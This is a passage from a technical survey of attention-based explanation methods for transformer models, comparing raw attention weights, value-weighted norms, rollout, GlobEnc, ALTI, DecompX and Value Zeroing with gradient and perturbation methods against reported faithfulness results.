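In the full calculation, less than a fifth of a token's new vector comes from other tokens, whereas almost all of it does if judged by attention weights alone. Most of the difference is due to the residual connection, which lowers BERT-base's figure by 63 percentage points, while normalisation lowers it by only 3.5. Across the 25 retrained models, the share from other tokens has a mean of 17.5% and a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points, making it much more stable than the relation with word frequency. This small share may explain why Kovaleva and colleagues could replace a head's attention with uniform weights, often without losing accuracy.

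A ratio of 22% means that the context vector is less than a third as long as the token's own. Kobayashi and colleagues give two reasons: f shortens vectors, and large attention weights tend to fall on short ones. The first reason explains little, since they estimate that f, summed over the heads, multiplies the length of a random vector by 0.88 in BERT-base, which alone would lower the ratio only to about 47%. In RoBERTa-base the factor is 1.30, so f lengthens vectors, yet the ratio is lower than BERT's. Most of the reduction must therefore come from the attention weights, which tend to be larger for short vectors and which average vectors that point in different directions.

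Context contributes more to masked tokens, 19% to 30% in the middle and deep layers compared with 15% to 20% overall. This makes sense because a masked token contains no word to preserve.

The ratio compares lengths, however, not amounts of information. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, note that the token vectors within a layer tend to point in similar directions, while the directions of the transformed vectors are spread much more evenly. Some of the length attributed to a token itself may therefore come from a component that all tokens share.

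Small contributions from other tokens also add up over many layers. If a token kept 81.2% of its vector in each of 12 layers and got none of the rest back through other tokens, only 8% of its final vector would come from the original token.

### Attention rollout

To follow tokens through several layers, Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout. It averages each layer's attention weights over the heads to get a matrix A, gives the residual connection half the influence, and multiplies the layers together:

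Â = 0.5A + 0.5I

R = Âᴸ · … · Â² · Â¹

Here I is the identity matrix, which represents each token keeping its own vector, and L is the number of layers. Suppose a text has two tokens, P and Q, and in both layers Â gives P's new vector as 0.7 P + 0.3 Q and Q's as 0.1 P + 0.9 Q. Q can enter P in the first layer and stay there (0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21), or stay in Q in the first layer and enter P in the second (0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27). Rollout adds these two contributions and assigns Q 48% of P's final vector.

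Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates the largest possible flow from an input token to a final vector. The computation required grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so later work has mostly used rollout.

Rollout assumes that attention contributes a fixed half of each layer's output, but Kobayashi and colleagues' measurements show that this overstates mixing in BERT by more than a factor of two. Rollout is still used. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applies it to an image classifier and notes that it gives the same result whichever class the model predicts. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) interprets its rollout scores more cautiously, as propagation through the attention weights rather than the exact evolution of the model's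 internal vectors.

### Replacing weights with norms in rollout

Rollout works with any matrix of scores between tokens. *GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) replaced the attention weights with vector lengths that also include the residual connections and both layer normalisations. It left out the feed-forward network's output because the network's nonlinear step doesn't split into a sum, but this output still affects the standard deviation that the second normalisation divides by.

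They then built up the method step by step on BERT-base models fine-tuned for three classification tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and hate speech (HateXplain). For each version, they calculated the rank correlation between the tokens' scores and a gradient-based score. To get the gradient-based score, they multiplied the gradient entry by entry by the token's input vector and took the length of the result.

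| Scores combined by rollout | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.11 | −0.06 | 0.12 |
| Weights, residual fixed at half | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, residual as measured | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Norms | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| Norms, residual fixed at half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Norms, residual as measured | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Norms, residual, first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
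| Norms, residual, both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Replacing weights with norms produced the largest gain on all three tasks, between 0.31 and 0.55. Adding the measured residual connection then gained another 0.23 to 0.29, and the two normalisations together added only 0.03 to 0.06. The order matters on HateXplain, where adding the measured residual to the weights first gains 0.41 and switching to norms afterwards gains only 0.13. But the version that combines weights with the measured residual takes its mixing ratios from GlobEnc, so it already depends partly on vector lengths.

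The residual connection thus has the largest effect on how much a layer seems to mix information between tokens, and vector length has the largest effect on which tokens rank as most important.

The collapse after the first normalisation is surprising because Kobayashi and colleagues' decomposition is exact up to that point. Modarressi and colleagues found that γ in the first normalisation has a few unusually large or small entries, and that γ in the second has opposite extremes in the same dimensions. Measuring a vector's length between the two therefore gives a few dimensions far too much influence, which the second normalisation largely corrects. An exact decomposition of an intermediate vector can still give a misleading ranking, as happens when value vectors are measured before the output matrix.

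Combining the layers with rollout also raises the correlation between GlobEnc's scores and the gradient-based score on SST-2, from 0.41 for the last layer alone to 0.77.

These correlations show that GlobEnc agrees with the gradient-based score, but not that either method is right. Showing that GlobEnc is the better of the two would require a test on the model.

### Closeness to the output

Ferrando and colleagues kept the decomposition of the attention block but replaced length with distance. They had two objections to norms: length ignores direction, and a few dimensions with very large entries dominate the Euclidean norm. Their method, ALTI, scores a token by how close its vector t comes to the block's output y:

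c = max(0, ‖y‖₁ − ‖y − t‖₁)

The scores at each position are then divided by their sum and combined across layers by rollout. The subscript 1 again stands for the sum of absolute values.

In the example with tokens A, B and C, the weighted vectors are (0.08, 0), (0.30, 0) and (0, 0.20), and the output is (0.38, 0.20). ALTI's formula gives scores of 0.08, 0.30 and 0.20, which equal the vectors' lengths. If A's vector is reversed, the output becomes (0.22, 0.20) and the scores become 0, 0.14 and 0.20. A scores zero because its vector now points away from the output. B still has the largest component in the output's direction, but it scores lower than C because its first entry, 0.30, exceeds the output's, 0.22.

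A distance therefore can't distinguish a vector that strongly reinforces the output from one that opposes it. If the output is y, the vectors 3y and −y are both twice y's length away from it, so both score zero.

Overshooting matters less when each token's vector is small compared with the output, which the low mixing ratios suggest is true of most context tokens. For such a vector, the Euclidean version of the score, ‖y‖ − ‖y − t‖, is approximately the component of t in the output's direction. This component is Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weight multiplied by the output's length, except that ALTI sets negative values to zero. ALTI therefore accounts for direction but doesn't show which tokens oppose the output.

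Ferrando and colleagues tested the method by deleting tokens from the input of trained classifiers. The table gives comprehensiveness for BERT, measured here as the average drop in the predicted class's probability after removing up to half of the tokens, highest-scoring first. Yelp and IMDB contain longer reviews than SST-2. The last task is to choose between a singular and a plural verb.

| Method | SST-2 | Yelp | IMDB | Verb agreement |
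|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout with attention weights | 0.074 | 0.076 | 0.090 | 0.108 |
| Rollout with norms, first normalisation only | 0.134 | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.273 |
| GlobEnc | 0.174 | 0.118 | 0.207 | 0.251 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.223 | 0.111 | 0.214 | 0.315 |
| ALTI with Euclidean distance | 0.300 | 0.212 | 0.286 | 0.374 |
| ALTI | 0.317 | 0.255 | 0.308 | 0.372 |

(A second table in the paper gives ALTI's result on Yelp as 0.221.)

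Norms do better than attention weights on every task, and distance does much better than norms, even in its Euclidean version. Most of the gain therefore comes from comparing vectors with the output rather than from the choice of norm.

The comparison in the second row is somewhat unfair to norms, however, because it uses the decomposition with only the first normalisation, the version that failed in GlobEnc's experiments. GlobEnc is the better comparison, and ALTI still clearly beats it. Adding the second normalisation to ALTI made almost no difference, so distance seems less sensitive than length to the extreme entries in γ. Neither study ran a removal test on norms with the residual connection and no normalisation, a version that had done nearly as well as GlobEnc in the correlations.

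### Attributing a nonlinear step

The feed-forward network's input is already a mixture of tokens, and the network can strengthen some parts of the mixture and weaken others, though it can't bring in new tokens. It multiplies the input by one matrix, applies an activation function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix. The activation function g leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so g(a + b) does not equal g(a) + g(b).

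Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps*, divided the result among the tokens with Integrated Gradients. This method increases all inputs from zero to their actual values in proportion and adds up how much each one changes the output along the way. If tokens contribute a₁, a₂ and so on to an entry with the total S, token j gets

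aⱼ ∫₀¹ g′(tS) dt = aⱼ × g(S) / S

because g(0) = 0. Each token thus gets a share of the output in proportion to its share of the input, and the shares add up exactly to g(S).

Suppose two tokens contribute 3 and −2 to an entry. The total is 1, and BERT's activation function turns it into 0.84, which scales the contributions to 2.52 and −1.68. If the tokens contribute 2 and −3 instead, the total is −1, the output is −0.16, and the contributions shrink to 0.32 and −0.48. The proportions within an entry never change, but the function scales some entries down much more than others. A token gains influence if its contribution lies mainly in the entries scaled down least.

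A token's share doesn't predict how much the output would change if the token were removed. Without the 3 in the first case, the total would be −2 and the output −0.05, so the output would change by 0.89 rather than by the 3's share of 2.52.

Kobayashi and colleagues applied this to BERT and RoBERTa models and to two small generative models, GPT-2 and OPT, with about 120 million parameters each. They measured how much each step changed the map of token contributions by taking 1 minus the rank correlation between the maps before and after it. The feed-forward network changed the map by 0.21 on average in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2.

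It mostly amplified links within a linguistic unit, such as the pieces of a split word or the words of a fixed expression. In GPT-2's third layer, for example, it amplified the contribution of "rather" to "than" in "She loves math rather than engaging in". Amplification correlated only weakly (0.06 to 0.14) with a measure of how often words occur together. The linguistic categories are less certain, because one of the researchers assigned them by hand after looking at the most amplified pairs.

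The next steps undo much of this change. In most layers, the second residual connection adds a vector more than twice as long as the feed-forward network's output. Normalisation then shrinks the few dimensions in which this output has extreme entries. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of dimensions that normalisation shrinks most, the feed-forward network's average effect on the map fell by more than half in BERT, to 0.09, and almost to zero in GPT-2, to 0.02.

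They suggest that the extreme entries mark possible changes, which normalisation then mostly cancels. But much of the apparent effect could come from the Euclidean norm, which gives large entries disproportionate influence. GlobEnc had the same problem when it measured vectors between the two normalisations.

Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, instead set one token's value vector to zero within a layer and measure how much the layer's output vectors change direction. Their method, Value Zeroing, covers the feed-forward network without having to divide a nonlinear function's output among tokens. Like the zeroing tests on language models, it can't detect the effect a token has by absorbing attention.

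### Carrying vectors instead of scores

Rollout reduces each vector to a single number before moving to the next layer. Suppose a word contributes to the final vector through two routes, adding (0.5, 0) through one and (−0.5, 0) through the other. These contributions cancel, but rollout still gives the word a positive score because it adds a positive number for each route.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, therefore keep the vectors. At every layer, they write each position's vector as a sum of parts, one for each token of the original input:

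xᵢ = Σₖ xᵢ←ₖ

Attention, leaving out the biases, turns the parts into new parts:

zᵢ←ₖ = Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ xⱼ←ₖ WⱽʰWᴼʰ

Information from token k reaches position i through every position j that already contains some of it. DecompX passes each token's part of the vectors through the residual connections, the normalisations and the feed-forward network, and divides each bias among the tokens according to the absolute value of its dot product with their parts. For the activation function, it multiplies each entry by g(S)/S. This is exactly the factor that the integral above gives, although Kobayashi and colleagues call it a coarse linear approximation, unlike their own method. The two methods differ mainly in how they treat biases.

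The last step goes through the classification head, the small network that turns the final [CLS] vector into a score for each class. Each token then has a signed number for each class, and these numbers add up to the class score, so vector lengths are no longer needed.

Modarressi and colleagues tested this by replacing the highest-scoring tokens with BERT's mask symbol. The table gives the average drop in the predicted class's probability. QNLI is the task of deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

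| Method | SST-2 | MNLI | QNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | 0.307 | 0.498 | 0.342 | 0.401 |
| GlobEnc with feed-forward network | 0.326 | 0.533 | 0.354 | 0.406 |
| ALTI | 0.416 | 0.515 | 0.355 | 0.469 |
| Gradient × input | 0.310 | 0.544 | 0.366 | 0.433 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.340 | 0.579 | 0.381 | 0.445 |
| DecompX | 0.627 | 0.703 | 0.453 | 0.612 |

GlobEnc does about as well on SST-2 as the gradient-based score it correlated with, and slightly worse on the other tasks. Adding the feed-forward network improves its results by at most 0.035. DecompX does much better on every task. When the SST-2 classifier saw only the 10% of tokens that DecompX ranked highest, its accuracy fell by 2.6 points, compared with 7.3 points for the next-best vector-based method.

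Modarressi and colleagues also removed DecompX's components one at a time. Removing the classification head worsened the results most, more than removing the feed-forward network, and removing the biases made only a slight difference. A version without any of these three still did better than GlobEnc, so carrying vectors also helped by itself.

The classification head matters so much partly because the test depends on whether a word supports or opposes the prediction. In a positive review with one critical word, that word may have a large effect on the final vector, so a score without a sign ranks it high. Masking it makes the positive prediction more confident, which counts against the score. DecompX gives the word a negative number and ranks it last. The gradient-based methods in the table are also computed for a specific class, but Modarressi and colleagues reduced their results to lengths,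 which discarded the sign.

DecompX still treats the attention weights as fixed, although they also depend on the tokens through the queries and keys. Its scores therefore leave out a token's influence on where other positions attend, even when that is the token's main effect.

### Generative models

Most of this evidence comes from BERT and related models. Modarressi and colleagues could not test DecompX on generative models because they lacked the computing resources, and the generative models in the feed-forward study are tiny by current standards. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights cover models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, but only one layer at a time.

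Rollout performed poorly when *AtMan* (2023), which introduces an explanation method based on manipulating attention, adapted it to a generative model. On SQuAD, a question-answering benchmark, rollout's mean average precision was 23.1, compared with 73.7 for the new method. On images, rollout put far too much importance on the last two patches, possibly because each position can attend only to earlier ones.

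Attention sinks create a further problem for rollout. The first token of a text attends only to itself, so it can gain influence over other positions, but they can't gain any over it. Suppose every position gives the first token 71% of its attention in every layer, which is the average for Llama 3.1 8B. If the residual connection counts for half, each layer transfers 35.5% of the other tokens' remaining influence to the first token. After 32 layers, rollout would attribute less than a millionth of the last position's vector to the rest of the text. Accounting for the first token's shorter value vectors and using a realistic share for the residual connection would slow this accumulation, but couldn't reverse it as long as the scores are positive.

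## Whether including value vectors repairs attention-based explanations

A token score can support the claim that certain tokens supplied most of the vector an attention head added, or the different claim that the model gave its answer because of certain words. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed ‖αf(x)‖ as a way to analyse attention, which concerns the first claim. People who show a heat map to explain a model's decision usually make the second, and researchers were already arguing in 2019 about whether attention weights support it.

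### The dispute of 2019

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance, and different weights should lead to a different prediction. They tested this mainly on BiLSTMs, which are recurrent networks. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and produces one vector per word, the hidden state hₜ. A single attention layer averages these vectors, and a classifier turns the average into a prediction:

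ŷ = σ(θ · Σₜ αₜhₜ)

Here θ contains the classifier's weights and σ turns the result into a probability. The hidden states do the job of value vectors.

Jain and Wallace compared the attention weights with a gradient for each word, calculated with the attention weights held fixed, and with leave-one-out, the change in the prediction when one word is removed. The table gives Kendall's τ, a rank correlation based on how many pairs of words two rankings put in the same order. Ranges cover the two classes of a task.

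| Task | Gradient, BiLSTM | Leave-one-out, BiLSTM | Gradient, simple encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30–0.31 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Baseball or hockey | 0.08–0.13 | 0.05–0.14 | 0.65–0.66 |
| Diabetes in hospital records | 0.38–0.47 | 0.38–0.44 | 0.68 |
| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Agreement is much better with the simple encoder, which processes each word separately, so hₜ depends on that word alone. Jain and Wallace suggest that agreement is worse with BiLSTMs because every hidden state can contain information from all the other words.

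If we ignore the encoder's biases, the gradient score in a two-class task equals αₜ|θ·hₜ| times a factor that all words share. It therefore ranks words differently from the attention weight αₜ only because of the hidden state hₜ. The correlation of about 0.65 in the last column, rather than 1, reflects how much the value vectors change the ranking, even when the encoder doesn't mix information between words.

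To test the second property, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights at random and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while leaving the prediction nearly unchanged. In one negative film review, the model attended mostly to "waste". Attending to "was" instead gave the same output, 0.01, and random shuffles changed it by a median of 0.006. The main exception was hospital records that the model classified as diabetic. A few words are decisive in those records, and shuffling the weights changed the prediction a lot.

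Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested only whether the weights correctly rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those vectors represent. They set some weights to zero in trained text classifiers and rescaled the rest to sum to 1, which amounts to deleting tokens. Deleting the item with the largest weight usually changed the output more than deleting a random one, but the predicted class stayed the same in the vast majority of cases.

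They then deleted items in order until the predicted class changed. Ordering by attention weight often took fewer deletions than a random order, and ordering by the gradient of the decision with respect to each weight took fewer still. In all 16 models whose encoders mix words or sentences, the gradient order needed fewer deletions than the attention-weight order at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more. Ordering by the product of the gradient and the weight often needed slightly fewer than the gradient alone.

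These two rankings already take the value vectors into account. As with Clark and colleagues' gradients for [SEP], the derivative with respect to αₜ is the dot product of hₜ with a vector g, which describes how the decision responds to the attention layer's output. The combined score is therefore αₜ(g·hₜ), which depends on the weight, the length of the hidden state and whether that state points in a direction that affects the decision. Serrano and Smith did not test length alone, so their result supports including value vectors but not the way norm-based analysis includes them.

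### The replies

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, were convinced by Jain and Wallace's correlations but not by their alternative attention weights. A trained part of the model computes the weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text without showing that any single model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation isn't false just because another one exists.

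They first set all the attention weights equal to check whether the tasks need attention at all. On the diabetes task, the F1 score (a measure of accuracy that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms) fell from 0.775 to 0.706. On a news classification task it fell only from 0.964 to 0.960, so the weights there can't explain much.

Then they trained complete models to copy the original's predictions while attending as differently as possible. These models made nearly the same predictions with very different attention weights. But when they used the weights to guide a simple network that sees each word in isolation, the new weights were mostly much less useful than the original ones. The table gives F1 scores for that network.

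| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| From the original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the alternative model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights evidently identify words that are useful for the task. The test doesn't show whether the BiLSTM itself relied on those words, because it measures how well a different network does with them. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternatives should concern anyone looking for the one true explanation of a prediction. They distinguish a faithful explanation from a plausible one, which only has to make sense to people.

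Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, questioned why researchers use attention to explain predictions at all. The usual aim is to tell a model's developer which input words mattered most for a prediction, and other methods are designed for that. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient for a word by the word's vector. Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. Occlusion blanks out a word and measures how the prediction changes. These methods cover the whole path from the input words to the prediction, while an attention weight describes one step.

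These findings do not transfer directly to transformers. Bastings and Filippova note that most of the dispute concerned BiLSTM text classifiers with a single attention layer, and Serrano and Smith list multi-head attention and self-attention among the forms they did not examine. Attention also matters less for classifying a single text than for translation, where making the weights equal makes the output much worse. But a transformer has many more steps between an attention weight and the prediction, so there are more ways for the weight to differ from the token's effect on the prediction.

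### Five objections

The same objections can be raised against attention weights in a transformer, and vector length answers some of them better than others.

| Objection to attention weights | Does ‖αf(x)‖ answer it? | What a full answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| A large weight may fall on a nearly empty vector | Yes, within a head | |
| Different weights can give the same output | Partly | A comparison of the vectors with each other |
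| A weight has no sign for or against the prediction | No | The vector's direction relative to the prediction |
| A position already mixes several words | No | Tracking words through earlier layers |
| Later layers may ignore what the head added | No | A gradient or a change to the model |

Kobayashi and colleagues set out to answer the first objection, with [SEP] as their main case. *Order in the Court* (2021), a study of disagreement between explanation methods, lists their method among the fixes for problems with raw attention weights.

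Alternative attention weights are easy to find in the recurrent classifiers because these models reduce the weighted average to one number. The new weights only have to sum to 1 and produce the same number. For a film review of 179 words, the average length in one dataset, this leaves 177 independent ways to change the weights. In a transformer head, the whole output vector has to stay the same, so alternative weights usually exist only when the input has more than 64 tokens.

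Vector length explains some of these cases. Moving weight between two tokens with near-zero vectors changes almost nothing, and ‖αf(x)‖ is small for both. But moving weight between two long, nearly identical vectors also changes little. Bastings and Filippova cite a finding that the hidden states of such recurrent networks are often very similar. If every hₜ is close to the same vector c, the average is close to c whatever the weights are. The lengths are then nearly equal too, so multiplying the weights by them leaves the original ranking in place. Norm-based analysis would therefore completely miss that the weights hardly matter, but measuring each vector's distance from the average would reveal it.

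Even in a head where the vectors differ, length can't show which answer a token supports. In the example with tokens A, B and C, the weighted vectors are (0.08, 0), (0.30, 0) and (0, 0.20). Suppose a classifier scores "positive" as the first number in the head's output minus the second. A then contributes 0.08, B 0.30 and C −0.20. Length correctly ranks C as the second most important token, but a heat map would show it as a reason for the positive prediction when it is a reason against it.

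*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) tests whether explanation methods correctly identify a feature as raising or lowering the prediction, across nine methods, eight model designs and six tasks. Attention weights and value-weighted attention cannot pass this test for tokens that lower the prediction, because their scores are never negative.

If the classifier used only the second number, A and B would contribute nothing, although B has the longest weighted vector. Something similar appears to be common in BERT, since Kovaleva and colleagues could often disable a head without losing accuracy. In those cases, the head's vectors were as long as before, but the model's accuracy did not depend on them.

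The mixing of words is harder to deal with because the value vector is computed from the mixture. A long f(x) at the position of "bank" shows that the position contributed a lot, but the content may come from "river", which an earlier layer mixed in. Serrano and Smith's experiments suggest how much this matters. When a recurrent encoder spread information over the whole text, they often had to delete a large share of the items to change a decision. They had to delete fewer when the encoder mixed only close neighbours, and far fewer when there was no encoder.

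Kobayashi and colleagues' low context-mixing ratios don't remove this problem. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* points out that what a token keeps through the residual connection is a share of its incoming vector, which already contains information from other words after the first layer.

Bastings and Filippova also mention a method for training models to hide their reliance on certain tokens by giving them small attention weights, even though the models still demonstrably use those tokens. Taking value vectors into account would reveal this reliance if the model compensated by making those tokens' value vectors longer, but not if the information came through other positions that had received it in an earlier layer.

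### What gradients and perturbations add

Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, worked out exactly how such methods relate to attention in a small transformer classifier. It has one attention layer with several heads and no residual connection, and it classifies a text from the output at [CLS]. For one head, let w be the classifier's weights, v a token's value vector, o the head's output and s the token's attention score before the softmax. Their formula for the gradient then gives

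gradient × input = α(w·v) + αs(w·v − w·o)

The first term, the token's signed contribution to the class score, equals α times the length of v, times the length of w, times the cosine of the angle between v and w. Value-weighted attention includes the first two factors but omits the cosine, so it can be large even for a vector that contributes nothing to the class score.

The second term describes the token's effect on the attention weights. If a token's attention score rises, it takes weight away from the other tokens. This raises the class score if the token's value favours the class more than the head's output does. Norm-based analysis has no counterpart to this term because it treats the weights as given.

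Lopardo and colleagues also analysed LIME, a perturbation method. LIME replaces random sets of words with a placeholder, records the predictions, and fits a simple formula in which each word has one coefficient. For long texts, the coefficient of a word that occurs once is approximately

(3/2)(α(w·v) − α′(w·v′))

where α′ and v′ are the attention weight and value vector for the placeholder at the same position. The leading term is the same as in the gradient formula. The second makes the placeholder the reference point instead of zero, so the explanation depends on the choice of placeholder. A word scores near zero if the placeholder would have contributed about the same.

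In their example, a sentiment model's attention weights rank "popular" as the most important word, but no other method does. All the methods mark "questionable" as important, but only LIME and gradient × input also give negative scores. Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradient and perturbation methods provide more useful explanations than attention weights. Their comparison did not include value-weighted attention. By their formulas, value weighting would correct for a very short v, but not for a v at right angles to w, where w·v is zero. The exact results also hold only for one layer, and approximation errors could build up in deeper networks.

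### The case for the corrected score

Despite these limitations, ‖αf(x)‖ is still accurate for a single head. The weighted vectors add up exactly to the head's output, so the score requires no approximation, placeholder or sampling. Replacing α with α‖f(x)‖ removes a large, well-documented error and needs no retraining.

Including value vectors also takes little extra computation. A layer already multiplies the joined averages of its heads by the output matrix. Applying each head's part of that matrix to every token's value vector takes about as much computation again, which is a small part of what running the layer requires. Gradient methods need a backward pass through the network, but Bastings and Filippova still call them extremely efficient. Computation is therefore not much of an argument against gradients, though it is one against methods that rerun the model for every token.

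Researchers can also use the corrected score to answer questions that saliency methods were not designed for, such as which head in layer 8 carries information from a noun to its verb. Bastings and Filippova exempt such research from their criticism and call understanding the role of attention a justified goal. Wiegreffe and Pinter's defence also applies here. Attention gives a partial view of how a model works, and including value vectors makes that view more accurate, though still incomplete.

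### Value Zeroing

Mohebbi and colleagues included value-weighted attention in a direct test when they introduced Value Zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. Their method measures how much the vector at position i depends on token j within one layer. It first runs the layer normally and records the output vector at i. It then sets token j's value vector to zero in all heads and runs the layer again. Queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. The score is the cosine distance between the two output vectors:

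Cᵢⱼ = 1 − cos(output without j's value, original output)

Repeating this for every token gives a table of scores. One can rescale each row to sum to 1 and combine the tables across layers with rollout.

Setting the value vectors to zero changes the output of the attention step by exactly the length that Kobayashi and colleagues' layer score measures. Value Zeroing measures this change after it has passed through the residual connection, both normalisations and the feed-forward network, so it can be seen as norm-based analysis with the measurement at the end of the layer.

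Cosine distance also changes the proportions. Suppose the position's own vector in the three-token example is (1, 1), so that the sum after the residual connection is (1.38, 1.20). Ignoring the later steps, removing A, B or C rotates this sum by 1.7, 7.0 or 5.1 degrees. The rescaled scores are 4%, 63% and 33%, compared with 14%, 52% and 34% by length. For small angles, cosine distance grows with the square of the angle, which gives larger rotations a disproportionate share of the score.

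The norm still has weaknesses. It has no sign, and it describes the vector at a position rather than the prediction. Zero is also not a neutral baseline, because zeroing a token's value vector removes that token's share of any constant that all the vectors contain.

Mohebbi and colleagues tested the method on grammatical agreement, where one cue word determines the right answer. In "The pictures of Martha [MASK] not disgust Anne", the cue word is "pictures", so the missing verb is "do" rather than "does". They used 2,138 such sentences and two versions of BERT-base. The original model chose correctly in 96% of cases, and a version trained further on the task chose correctly in 99%.

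Raw attention weights emphasized the cue words less than random scores did. Multiplying the weights by vector length improved the results considerably, and Value Zeroing did best. This is a test of plausibility, since people decided which word should matter. However, the model's accuracy is so high that it must be using the cue.

In a second test, they trained a classifier to predict whether the cue was singular or plural from the masked position's vector at each layer. They correlated its success at each layer with how much each score emphasised the cue there. A third test compared the scores, combined over all layers, with blank-out scores, which measure how far the probability of the right answer falls when a word is missing from the input. In the table, "original" and "trained" refer to the two versions of BERT, and all figures are rank correlations.

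| Score | Layer test, original | Layer test, trained | Blank-out, original | Blank-out, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Attention weights | 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Norms | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Norms, residual | −0.35 | −0.24 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Norms, residual, first normalisation | 0.12 | 0.17 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc | −0.01 | −0.12 | −0.01 | −0.09 |
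| ALTI | −0.01 | −0.12 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The layer test is weak evidence. It has only 12 data points, one per layer, so the gap between 0.52 and 0.65 means little. The classifier's success also rises steadily through the network, because later layers retain information from earlier ones. A score therefore does well if it places the use of the cue late. Gradient × input places it early and gets −0.96 and −0.99. The test also compares scores with the level of the classifier's success at each layer, although a layer that retrieves the noun's number should cause an increase in that success.

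The blank-out test measures effects on predictions more directly. Including vector length turns a slightly negative correlation into a positive one, and following the change through the whole layer improves it further. All the correlations are low, however, and even 0.31 accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the rankings. Part of the reason may be that blank-out scores can be positive or negative. Blanking out a misleading noun can raise the probability of the right verb, but every method in the table would score that noun's influence as positive.

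The results also conflict with those from the development of GlobEnc, where adding the measured residual connection to norms greatly improved agreement with a gradient-based score. In this comparison, adding it removes nearly all of the agreement with blank-out scores, and GlobEnc does no better than chance. The two evaluations use different tasks and different standards of comparison. *Order in the Court*, as Lopardo and colleagues summarise it, warns against judging one explanation method by its agreement with another when the true answer is unknown. Blank-out is a better standard than a gradient because it changes the model's input, but Bastings and Filippova point out that a sentence with a missing word is unlike the training data, which can itself alter a prediction.

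### Comparisons on generative models

Value Zeroing takes a lot of computation on long texts because it reruns every layer once for each token. A prompt of 2,000 tokens takes about as much computation as 2,000 extra runs of the model. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) uses the method to trace how cue words influence a target word in each layer, a task with short inputs. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) describes the method as computationally heavy and proposes Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention maps for each generated token.

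Attention weights alone can miss the difference between a model's success and failure. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions not to use a particular word, which models sometimes disobey. In the cases where most failures occur, the forbidden word in the instruction gets an average attention weight of 0.011 when the model fails and 0.012 when it succeeds. The words "Do not" get 0.006 either way. The paper describes attention weights as a routing signal that does not directly show what information the model uses. The comparison averages over heads and leaves out value vectors, so the cause of the failures could be in a few heads, in the value vectors or in the feed-forward networks.

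Some recent methods use value vectors without measuring their length. *Can Vision-Language Models Count?* (2025) multiplies each attention weight by the gradient with respect to that weight, sets negative gradients to zero, and combines the results across layers. As in Serrano and Smith's product, the gradient depends on the transformed vector and its direction relative to the prediction. This answers the objection that later layers may ignore a vector, at least for small changes, and it gives a separate map for each output token, which rollout can't do. Setting negative gradients to zero discards the tokens that oppose the prediction. The paper describes its maps as more faithful than those of plain rollout.

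A prompt can influence a model's answer indirectly, through words the model generates before the answer. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) links the attributions of successive tokens in a graph. On two datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the graph improved the results of five existing attribution methods in all 40 comparisons, by 11% on average and at most 30%. The average gain on mathematics problems was 16%. A score for a single head or position cannot include this indirect influence, even if it accounts for value vectors.

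Researchers also haven't settled how to compare the methods fairly. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that the methods' scores differ in scale and density, which can affect tests of faithfulness. For example, if a test keeps words in proportion to their scores, a method that scores many words highly leaves the model more of the text. Cunningham and Muça Cirone avoided this problem by removing tokens in rank order. But they compared value-weighted attention only with other attention-based scores, so their tests don't show how it compares with gradients or relevance propagation on large generative models.
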